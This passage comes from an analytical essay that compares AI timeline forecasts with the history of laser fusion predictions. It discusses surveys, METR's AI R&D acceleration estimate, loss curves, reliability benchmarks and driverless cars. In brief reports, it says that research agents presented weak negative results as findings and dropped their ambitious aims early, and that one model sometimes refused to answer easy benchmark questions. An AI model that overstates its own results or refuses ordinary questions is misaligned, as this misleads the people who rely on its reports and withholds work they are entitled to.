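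SAR concerns a single kind of work, so someone could expect it in 2027 and still expect AGI decades later. TED-AI is harder to reconcile with the panel's dates. It demands more skill than the panel's AGI, though it need not be cheap, on sale or recognised by anyone. If it arrived before 2028, a company would still have to sell it at a tolerable price and the panel would have to recognise it. Those steps might take a few years, but hardly twenty. The AI Futures Project gives TED-AI's level of skill at least a 35 per cent chance before 2028, while the median expert gave the panel's less demanding AGI about 20 per cent by 2039, so most of the gap must be a difference of belief.

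Timing and assumptions may explain some of the remaining difference. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematics results and before METR reported in November on the pace of research at Anthropic. The panel also had to account for the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, which the AI Futures Project set aside.

The wording of a survey question can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked instead about "full automation of labor", which seems to follow almost at once, researchers gave a median more than 69 years later, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Researchers whose answers depend this much on wording have probably not settled on a date. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier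 than in a similar survey the year before. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 from an older poll that used a looser definition.

The wording of LEAP's questions also caused trouble. Some are about what the panel will come to agree on, which is not quite the same as what will happen. The institute revised its first account of the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, after a critic pointed out that it had reported answers about future agreement as predictions of what would happen.

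The AI Futures Project's dates have a different weakness in that they depend heavily on one recent measurement. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent.

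A surprise of that size could mean that their model was wrong, the measurement was wrong, or both were partly wrong. METR's own range was 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues mostly trust the measurement. They kept using the model but discarded the runs that did not match the measurement, which gave a median date for SAR of February 2027. They have not settled on why the model failed to predict the speed-up.

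They also tried simpler methods, most of which extend a recent trend, and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because several of the methods use evidence from the same company, much as KMS and Livermore shared an assumption in 1972.

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved earlier three times this year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a slightly earlier forecast in August, and the large change followed in November. Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a run of revisions in one direction suggests that they are adjusting too slowly. But three is a short run, since three coin tosses would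 all land the same way a quarter of the time.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel previously wrote that AI was becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predicted, but more useful only at the slower rate predicted by pessimists. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many others remain sceptical.

### Whether a discount would have helped

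A blanket discount would have made forecasters as a group less accurate in these years. Halving every probability in the 2022 tournament would have lowered the experts' estimate of the chance of IMO gold in 2025 from 9 per cent to about 4, making it less accurate. Discounting would also have worsened the tournament's forecasts of benchmark scores, most of the AI Digest forecasts and the panel's forecasts for FrontierMath.

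But people who cite laser fusion usually doubt the confident claims of the companies that build AI, rather than superforecasters' predictions. Moving the companies' predicted dates later would have made them more accurate, but only a small correction was needed. By Todd's rule of thumb, the predicted wait should have been multiplied by between one and three, far less than the factor of fifty needed to correct the *Newsweek* prediction.

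Doubting a company's forecasts is reasonable, but it doesn't make a survey's forecasts more accurate. If a company leader said that AI would reach a milestone in six months and it took a year, a listener who doubled the estimate would have been right. A listener who instead adopted the typical researcher's date might have been wrong by many years, as happened with mathematics.

Todd's rule concerns claims about the next six months or so. If a leader promises human-level AI in five years, the rule would imply a wait of five to 15 years, but nobody has shown that it holds over such a period. Simon's prediction was also longer-term and broader than the claims the rule covers, and it remains unfulfilled after more than three times the period he gave.

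### Projecting the recent misses forward

Many of the recent misses share a cause. Progress sped up in 2024 and most forecasters did not expect the faster trend to last, so their forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue were all wrong together. These misses are some evidence that forecasters still underestimate the pace of progress and should move every date earlier, but they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Similarly, the four missed dates for laser fusion ignition were little more evidence than one missed date would have been.

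Forecasters have also adjusted. Todd says that he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates a long way. Anyone who now corrects further for past slowness may be correcting twice. If the faster trend fades, forecasters who have just adopted it will overshoot.

The milestones that arrived early were mostly easy to state and easy to check. Cotra points out that she chose hers partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. She does not think their early arrival means she should automatically raise her odds of more extreme events. In August, AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding, which takes months of reliability and judgment with no correct answers to check against.

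Among participants in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the questions settled so far and views on long-term risks, so skill at short-range questions does not show who is right about distant ones. The next questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

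## How progress in AI differs from progress in laser fusion

Forecasters have recently underestimated how well AI would score on tests, but AGI could still be further away than commercial fusion. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong argued in 2021 that it was. The contributor wrote that scientists fully understood the physics of fusion, agreed on a blueprint and had formed a worldwide consortium with tens of billions of dollars to build it. For AGI, according to the same post, nobody agreed on the rules that would govern it, most experts thought existing designs would fail at any size, and many people already considered projects costing tens of millions of dollars too expensive.

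One reader replied that experts kept underestimating how long fusion would take and overestimating how long AI would take. The author answered that people had been too optimistic about thinking machines ever since Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. The author's point fits early AI forecasts, while the reader's fits recent ones.

A second reader said that funding reflects what politicians and the public think of a technology rather than how hard it is. A fair comparison with a decades-long fusion project would also count all AI researchers' spending on computing hardware over the same period, rather than the cost of training one model. A third doubted that known physics and a determined sponsor say much about whether a technology will be built. Hitler's planned network of extra-wide railways needed no dramatic new technology but was never built, while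 almost everyone now carries a smartphone.

The history of laser fusion supports the third reply, since the breakeven forecasts failed even though physicists knew the relevant laws.

Some of the premises about AI are more out of date than others. The premise about money was clearly out of date by the end of 2025, when three leading AI companies had annualised revenue of $30.4 billion. The premise about designs was disputable even then, and larger versions of the existing designs, with extra training, have since done far more than it implies. Nobody knows whether these designs can reach AGI without a new idea. The premise about rules is the least out of date, because developers can measure steady trends but have no theory of which abilities will appear when.

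The author also gave fusion less than an even chance of producing "positive energy" by 2035, the target date for ITER, an international magnetic fusion machine. NIF did so in December 2022, as measured by target gain, so the post was probably too pessimistic about fusion as well.

### Usefulness short of the goal

Laser fusion shots that fall short of breakeven are useless as a source of energy, and so far the shots that have passed it have been too. Laser fusion has therefore never had customers for its energy, and NIF's budget came from a weapons programme with other priorities. By contrast, people have paid for AI models at every stage since ChatGPT, and their money helps fund the next model.

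Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, which didn't require any company to speed up. For example, two companies of equal size that grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year will together grow 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second. Todd left open whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold once it earned most of the revenue.

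Revenue keeps research going, but it is weak evidence about when a particular milestone will arrive. Some AI milestones may also behave like thresholds. If a job takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish the job less than 1 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent it finishes 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it finishes 90 per cent of the time. Someone who counted only finished jobs would see a long run of failures and then sudden success, much as NIF's yield stayed low for years and then jumped.

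An AI model that can't finish a job may still do many of the steps while a person checks them, and a company can charge for that. This income makes AI research less likely to run out of money before it reaches the threshold for doing the whole job, but it doesn't bring that threshold any closer.

### How quickly each field can experiment

Laser fusion physicists spent much of their time waiting for a bigger laser, and progress was slow even with the right one.

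AI researchers can learn a lot from small, cheap experiments. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) asked whether AI had improved more through better training data or better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models using combinations of recipes and texts from different years, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing power needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold.

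Patel and Han's largest training runs each used about 10¹⁹ calculations, which a chip doing 400 trillion calculations a second would finish in about seven hours. In effect, they repeated six years of the field's public progress at a small scale, which nobody could do with lasers.

Experiments on the small Cyclops laser made its targets look better than they were, because they stayed too cool to produce the hot electrons that later spoiled the Shiva laser's targets. In AI, small experiments can instead make an improvement look less useful than it is. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses changes that help large models a lot but do little for small ones, or even harm them. In an invented example, a design change makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient, so a small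 test would make the change look barely worth having.

Improvements of this kind also make it harder to tell how much progress comes from ideas. If an old idea starts to help only because computers have become more powerful, researchers may credit the gain to their latest work. Davidson thinks this distortion is small because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, but he is guessing how they measure it and asks them to publish the data.

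Full-scale attempts are much rarer than small ones in AI too. OpenAI's public record of its base models since GPT-3.5 has only 13 entries. But the gaps between attempts are shorter than in laser fusion. In *gw's Shortform*, the anonymous LessWrong contributor gw (2026) cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, and infers that OpenAI's last two big advances in pretraining came five or six months apart. In laser fusion, eight years separated Shiva from Nova, and 23 separated Nova from NIF. An AI developer whose new model disappointed as badly as Shiva did could probably try something different within a year.

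### Trends measured on real systems

Most AI trends come from testing systems that exist, whereas the kilojoule estimate came from simulating an implosion that nobody had produced. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. On this scale, Epoch AI rated OpenAI's o3 at 147 in April 2025, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 159 in March 2026.

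Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four records of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence that progress had sped up, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Nobody could have checked the laser fusion forecasts of 1972 this way, because there were no implosion results to compare them with.

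In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the pretraining loss of the company's models. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages the loss over pieces of text, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next piece a geometric average probability of about 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

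overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the levels that OpenAI singled out:

| Loss | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | Further transformative capabilities, which OpenAI expects |

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

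People disagree about what caused the change. Pachocki thinks that AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and the steep part of the curve might be the start of it. The LessWrong contributor gw has a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If gw is right, the curve may flatten once OpenAI has caught up.

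The curve may also be partly a measurement artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI had little unseen text to test on and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces.

These explanations imply very different dates. At the rate since February, the loss would fall from 0.76 to OpenAI's window of 0.68 to 0.70 in five or six months. At the earlier rate, it would take roughly three years. Even with a trend measured on real systems, a forecaster still has to guess which rate will continue.

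Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while they became far more capable.

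Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but adds that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much this omission matters, using models that anyone can download. Among downloadable models with equal loss, capability scores still rose over time, about half as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models overall.

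Some researchers skip loss and predict test scores directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple power law described accuracy on several popular benchmarks, provided that the amount of training text stayed in proportion to the size of the model. In its simplest form the law is

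−log(accuracy) ∝ 1/C^α

where C is the computing power used in training and α is a constant. Each time C grows by a certain factor, the left-hand side halves. Accuracy might then go from 25 per cent to 50, then 71, then 84. But other researchers, who pooled published results on the link between loss and performance, found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. Small changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely.

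Laser fusion had measured trends too. But even someone who foresaw the growth in laser energy in 1972 could not have predicted when breakeven would come, because nobody knew how large a laser it needed. NIF's yields also improved for years before ignition, while officials still doubted that it would ever ignite.

Anyone who uses trends in loss to predict when models will gain a new ability is in much the same position as laser fusion forecasters were. They can extrapolate the loss, but they don't know how low it must fall before the ability appears. A milestone defined as a test score avoids this problem, since the trend and the milestone measure the same thing. That may be why simple extrapolation has worked better for benchmarks than it would have for fusion breakeven.

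### AI that speeds up AI research

A new laser helped physicists design the next one mainly by showing them what had gone wrong. AI models do some AI research themselves, by writing code and running experiments, so progress in AI might speed up further progress.

The best evidence for this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

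The estimate depends on how one analyses the benchmarks, and other choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. It suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

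If the faster pace lasts, a milestone that would have taken six years at the old pace will take about three. Across METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, it would take between 2 and 4.6 years.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much research labour would have to increase to double the pace of AI progress. If more computing power and better methods had each supplied half of progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, it must rise ninefold, the square of the threefold speed-up in methods.

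Cotra's range for this step is four- to ninefold. She suggests the figure is now closer to ten, because researchers find the easy improvements first and then need more and more labour to keep up the pace. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve. The agreement is encouraging, but her calculation starts from METR's estimate and a very simple model, and the staff were judging their own productivity.

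Direct measurements of productivity are less clear. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output, though some colleagues disagreed. METR's experiment in early 2025 found that AI made software developers 19 per cent slower. METR (2026) thinks that developers probably gain more from AI now, but its follow-up gave only very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who used several AI agents at once.

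METR's estimate for Anthropic also covers only well-specified tasks, and research also requires judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on a wider set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models were asked to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which it can't easily do for the choice of a new research direction. If judgment improves slowly, it could limit the pace of research once AI has sped up everything else.

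Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word that it saw none. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

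There are still reasons to take the estimate seriously. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its expectations. Anthropic also doesn't seem to have exaggerated its progress to METR. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KMS, by contrast, had no outside auditor check its codes before it told shareholders when to expect breakeven.

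### Spending and falling costs

The American government spent less than $7 billion (in 1992 dollars) on inertial fusion between 1963 and 2000, or perhaps $15 billion in today's money. By the end of 2025, three AI companies were taking in about twice that each year, and investors gave them more. The fusion budget shrank at times, while AI revenue has so far multiplied every year. AI's funding could shrink too if customers or investors lost interest, but it starts from a far higher level.

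The cost of a given result has also fallen unusually fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

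At this pace, if a forecaster underestimated the cost of an AI ability by as large a factor as people underestimated the laser energy needed for ignition, the ability could arrive about three years late instead of fifty. The kilojoule estimate was too low by about eleven doublings, which take over fifty years at the rate laser energy grew. A cost that falls 13-fold a year halves about every 3.2 months, so eleven halvings take about three years.

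Three years is probably too short for many abilities. Roodman and Bye measured how quickly a level of performance becomes cheaper once a model has reached it, and nobody can measure that for an ability no model has. The price also falls more slowly over time, by 66 per cent a quarter at first and 32 per cent two years later. One reader of their article objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors' subsidies may explain part of the fall. Another pointed out that the price of an answer leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of having a person check the result. That reader expected the full cost of finished work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

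## AI claims that resemble the fusion forecasts

AI claims vary in how closely they resemble the laser fusion forecasts. A claim that AI will score higher on an existing test has little in common with the kilojoule estimate. A claim that AI will do long jobs reliably without supervision is more like it, although researchers have started to measure the losses involved, and those losses have been shrinking fast. The claim that AI will soon do all AI research by itself is the closest match.

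### Four features of the 1972 forecasts

The forecasters of 1972 and 1973 were predicting results under untested conditions. No one had observed a laser-driven implosion, let alone one that compressed fuel 10,000-fold. The laser energy required also depended steeply on coupling efficiency, which nobody had measured. Kidder later calculated that halving this efficiency would multiply the required energy about tenfold. The forecasters also assumed ideal conditions, such as a perfectly round implosion. Some of them needed money, as KMS did when it told its shareholders to expect breakeven by the end of 1973.

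These features affect forecasts in different ways. Untested conditions and steep dependence make errors large, but not in any particular direction. Assuming ideal conditions makes forecasts too optimistic. A forecaster's need for money may cause no error, but it makes their confidence poor evidence, so others need to be able to check the reasoning.

| Feature | Higher score on an existing test | Reliable unsupervised work | Full automation of AI research |
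|---|---|---|---|
| Untested conditions | No, AI has already taken the test | Partly, since many trials are short or supervised | Yes, people still direct the research |
| Steep dependence on an unmeasured quantity | Rarely | Yes, on the error rate, though people can measure it | To some extent, on how much of the work needs people |
| Ideal conditions | Yes, but the claim is about those same conditions | Often | Often |
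| Forecaster needs money | Sometimes | Often | Often |

Laser fusion gives almost no reason to discount a claim about how the next AI model will score on a test, because that model will face the same tidy questions as the last one. There is more reason for doubt when someone uses the score to predict something else, such as performance at work, because most work lacks a test's tidy questions and clear answers.

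### From code to finished software

Programmers leave records of every stage of their work, so programming is a good place to look for losses between a task and its result. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used public activity and Microsoft's internal records to find out when each developer started using an AI tool. They compared each of these developers with a similar one in the same calendar week a year earlier, because a current developer with no record of using AI may be using it privately.

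People may also adopt a tool just as they are about to work harder, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To limit this problem, the researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI.

The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

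| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. A forecast that releases would grow as fast as lines of code would have overestimated their growth by a factor of 13.

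Demirer and his co-authors explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for extra effort. A simple version of such a model, with invented equal weights, is

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and effort both start at one, so does output. With effort held constant, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Raising output by 25 per cent takes about 3.5 times as much code, and no amount of code can raise it by more than 26 per cent. The input needed for a given result grows very steeply, as in laser fusion, but here output also has an upper limit.

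In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had generally risen, but they found no increase in total use of new apps during the three months after launch.

These figures may overstate the losses. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly. Some of the missing releases may also be late. Quartz (2026) reports that code may take weeks or months to reach a release, and that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025.

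### Being right every time

Anyone who lets AI work unsupervised needs it to be right nearly every time, but most tests measure how often it is right on a single try. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and kept only those that at least one of several leading models got wrong at least once in four tries.

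Four people then tried each question without a calculator or the internet, and the team kept only those that at least three of them answered correctly. After further checks, 136 questions remained. Each had three variants that changed details such as names or layout but required the same skill, which made 544 questions in all. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

The strict score is the chance that a model gets a question and its three variants right on four tries each, or 16 answers in all. If a model answered a question correctly on *c* of its six tries, the chance that four tries picked at random are all correct is

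C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. This is one if all six answers were correct, but only 5/15, or a third, if five were. The team multiplies the four results together. A model that gives one wrong answer in 24 therefore gets 96 per cent on single tries but a strict score of 33 per cent for that group of questions.

The best five models scored 96 to 98 per cent on single tries but averaged 86 per cent on the strict score. Gaps between models could also be much wider on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the strict score, partly because it sometimes refused to answer.

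The fall from 97 per cent to 86 is smaller than it would be if errors were random. A model that made random errors 3 per cent of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61 per cent of the time. The leading models did better because their errors fell mostly on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. A company can look for these consistent failures and keep that work for people, which it can't do with random errors.

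The error rates are also higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions, because the team chose questions that models had failed. The test does not show that people are more reliable either. Individual people answered 91 per cent of the 136 original questions correctly, but they did not answer each question 16 times.

The kind of work matters more than the average score. Mistakes in reading images caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its strict score rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but only 3 points on visual ones. A claim that AI will soon work unsupervised from drawings or photographs therefore warrants more scepticism than the same claim about text.

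### How quickly the losses can shrink

Newer models lose less. On the strict score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 50 per cent and its successor, Fable 5.2, got 74 per cent. Scores on a test of paid work have changed even more.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as animations, architectural designs and data analysis, most of which a professional had already done. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours. The agent receives the same instructions and files as the professional. Human evaluators then compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

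In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or about six projects in 240. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3 per cent for the new model, or about 99 projects, and rates between 17.9 and 21.3 per cent for three other models. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months.

Such a sudden rise may occur partly because the index counts nearly good enough work as a failure, much as a fusion shot just short of ignition releases little energy. Mazeika and colleagues also compared the agents' work with one another's and found steady improvement even when almost none of it would have satisfied a client.

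The test conditions are still fairly favourable to AI, because the researchers left out projects that involved dealing with other people and every project came with complete instructions. Even so, the best model succeeds on only 41 per cent of projects, so a client has to check all of its work. At that rate, AI is useful to someone who can tell good work from bad, but it isn't reliable enough to work unsupervised.

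### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest precedent within AI for a promise of reliable unsupervised work. In September 2012, when California passed a law allowing such cars on its roads, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. In September 2016, John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

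Brin's forecast was the least wrong. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, eight years after Brin had promised one within about five. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, the year Zimmer had expected self-driving cars to take over. Tesla started carrying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, using a small number of cars in Austin, Texas, each with an employee on board.

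The promises of driverless cars resembled the fusion forecasts in several ways. The cars had driven well with a person ready to take over, often on familiar roads in good weather, and the companies needed investors. The required error rate was also so low that nobody could have measured it. If a car covers *n* miles without a certain kind of accident, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the accident rate is below about three per *n* miles. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so showing with the same confidence that driverless cars are less deadly would take about 250 million miles without a death.

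Injuries are more common than deaths, so injury rates take fewer miles to measure. In Waymo's own analyses, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars give hundreds of thousands of rides a week.

Waymo's cars have also had trouble with less common situations. In May 2025 the company announced a software recall after some cars hit gates and chains. It issued another that December after cars drove past stopped school buses.

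As in laser fusion, the length of the delay depends on what the forecaster promised. A working self-driving service in one city took about 1.6 times as long as Brin expected, whereas people still drive most of Lyft's passengers ten years after Zimmer's prediction. Other AI work may reach its goals faster, because a program that fails a test does no harm and the AI can try again. The laser fusion precedent fits best where mistakes are dangerous or hard to spot.

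### Whether people and organisations set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will change society much more slowly than its abilities improve. They use "normal" to include technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than any lack of ability will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They also complain that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

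This is mainly a reason to discount claims about AI's effects, not its abilities. Someone could accept all of it and still expect AI to pass any given test next year. But Narayanan and Kapoor have doubts about reliability. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper they co-wrote, which suggests that developers should measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

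*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, applies the argument to programming. It divides the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that people will answer for. AI has taken over much of the building, and the essay cites the small rise in releases as evidence that people still limit the other two. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to continue even as AI improves, because once AI can make a decision, people will move on to harder ones. This prediction is difficult to test, since any decision that AI takes over stops counting as evidence against it.

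The best-known reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, comes from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. It predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will be capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

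Narayanan (2026) grants part of the point in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the framework holds unless something like self-improving AI causes a sudden break with the past. The two sides therefore disagree most about whether AI can automate AI research and what would follow if it did.

### Automating AI research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly than most benchmarks do. They gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the AI model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

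The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed clearly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested good ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and presented the weak negative results as findings. For both papers, they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

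Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The main model, Claude Opus 4.8, is no longer among the best. But when the team repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He argues that AI research is unusual because it offers many ways to check progress, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. Improvements made for one task also spread to others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also worked well for many other tasks. AI that is good only at AI research might therefore produce AI that is good at most things.

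Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers, objects that choosing a measure AI can't game is most of the work. The failed papers support her objection, because the agents had plenty of feedback but lacked the judgment to use it. Patel's case is stronger for the parts of research where someone has already chosen a good measure.

How much the remaining human work would slow things down is easy to calculate but hard to measure. If people must still do a share *h* of the work at the old speed, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

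1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

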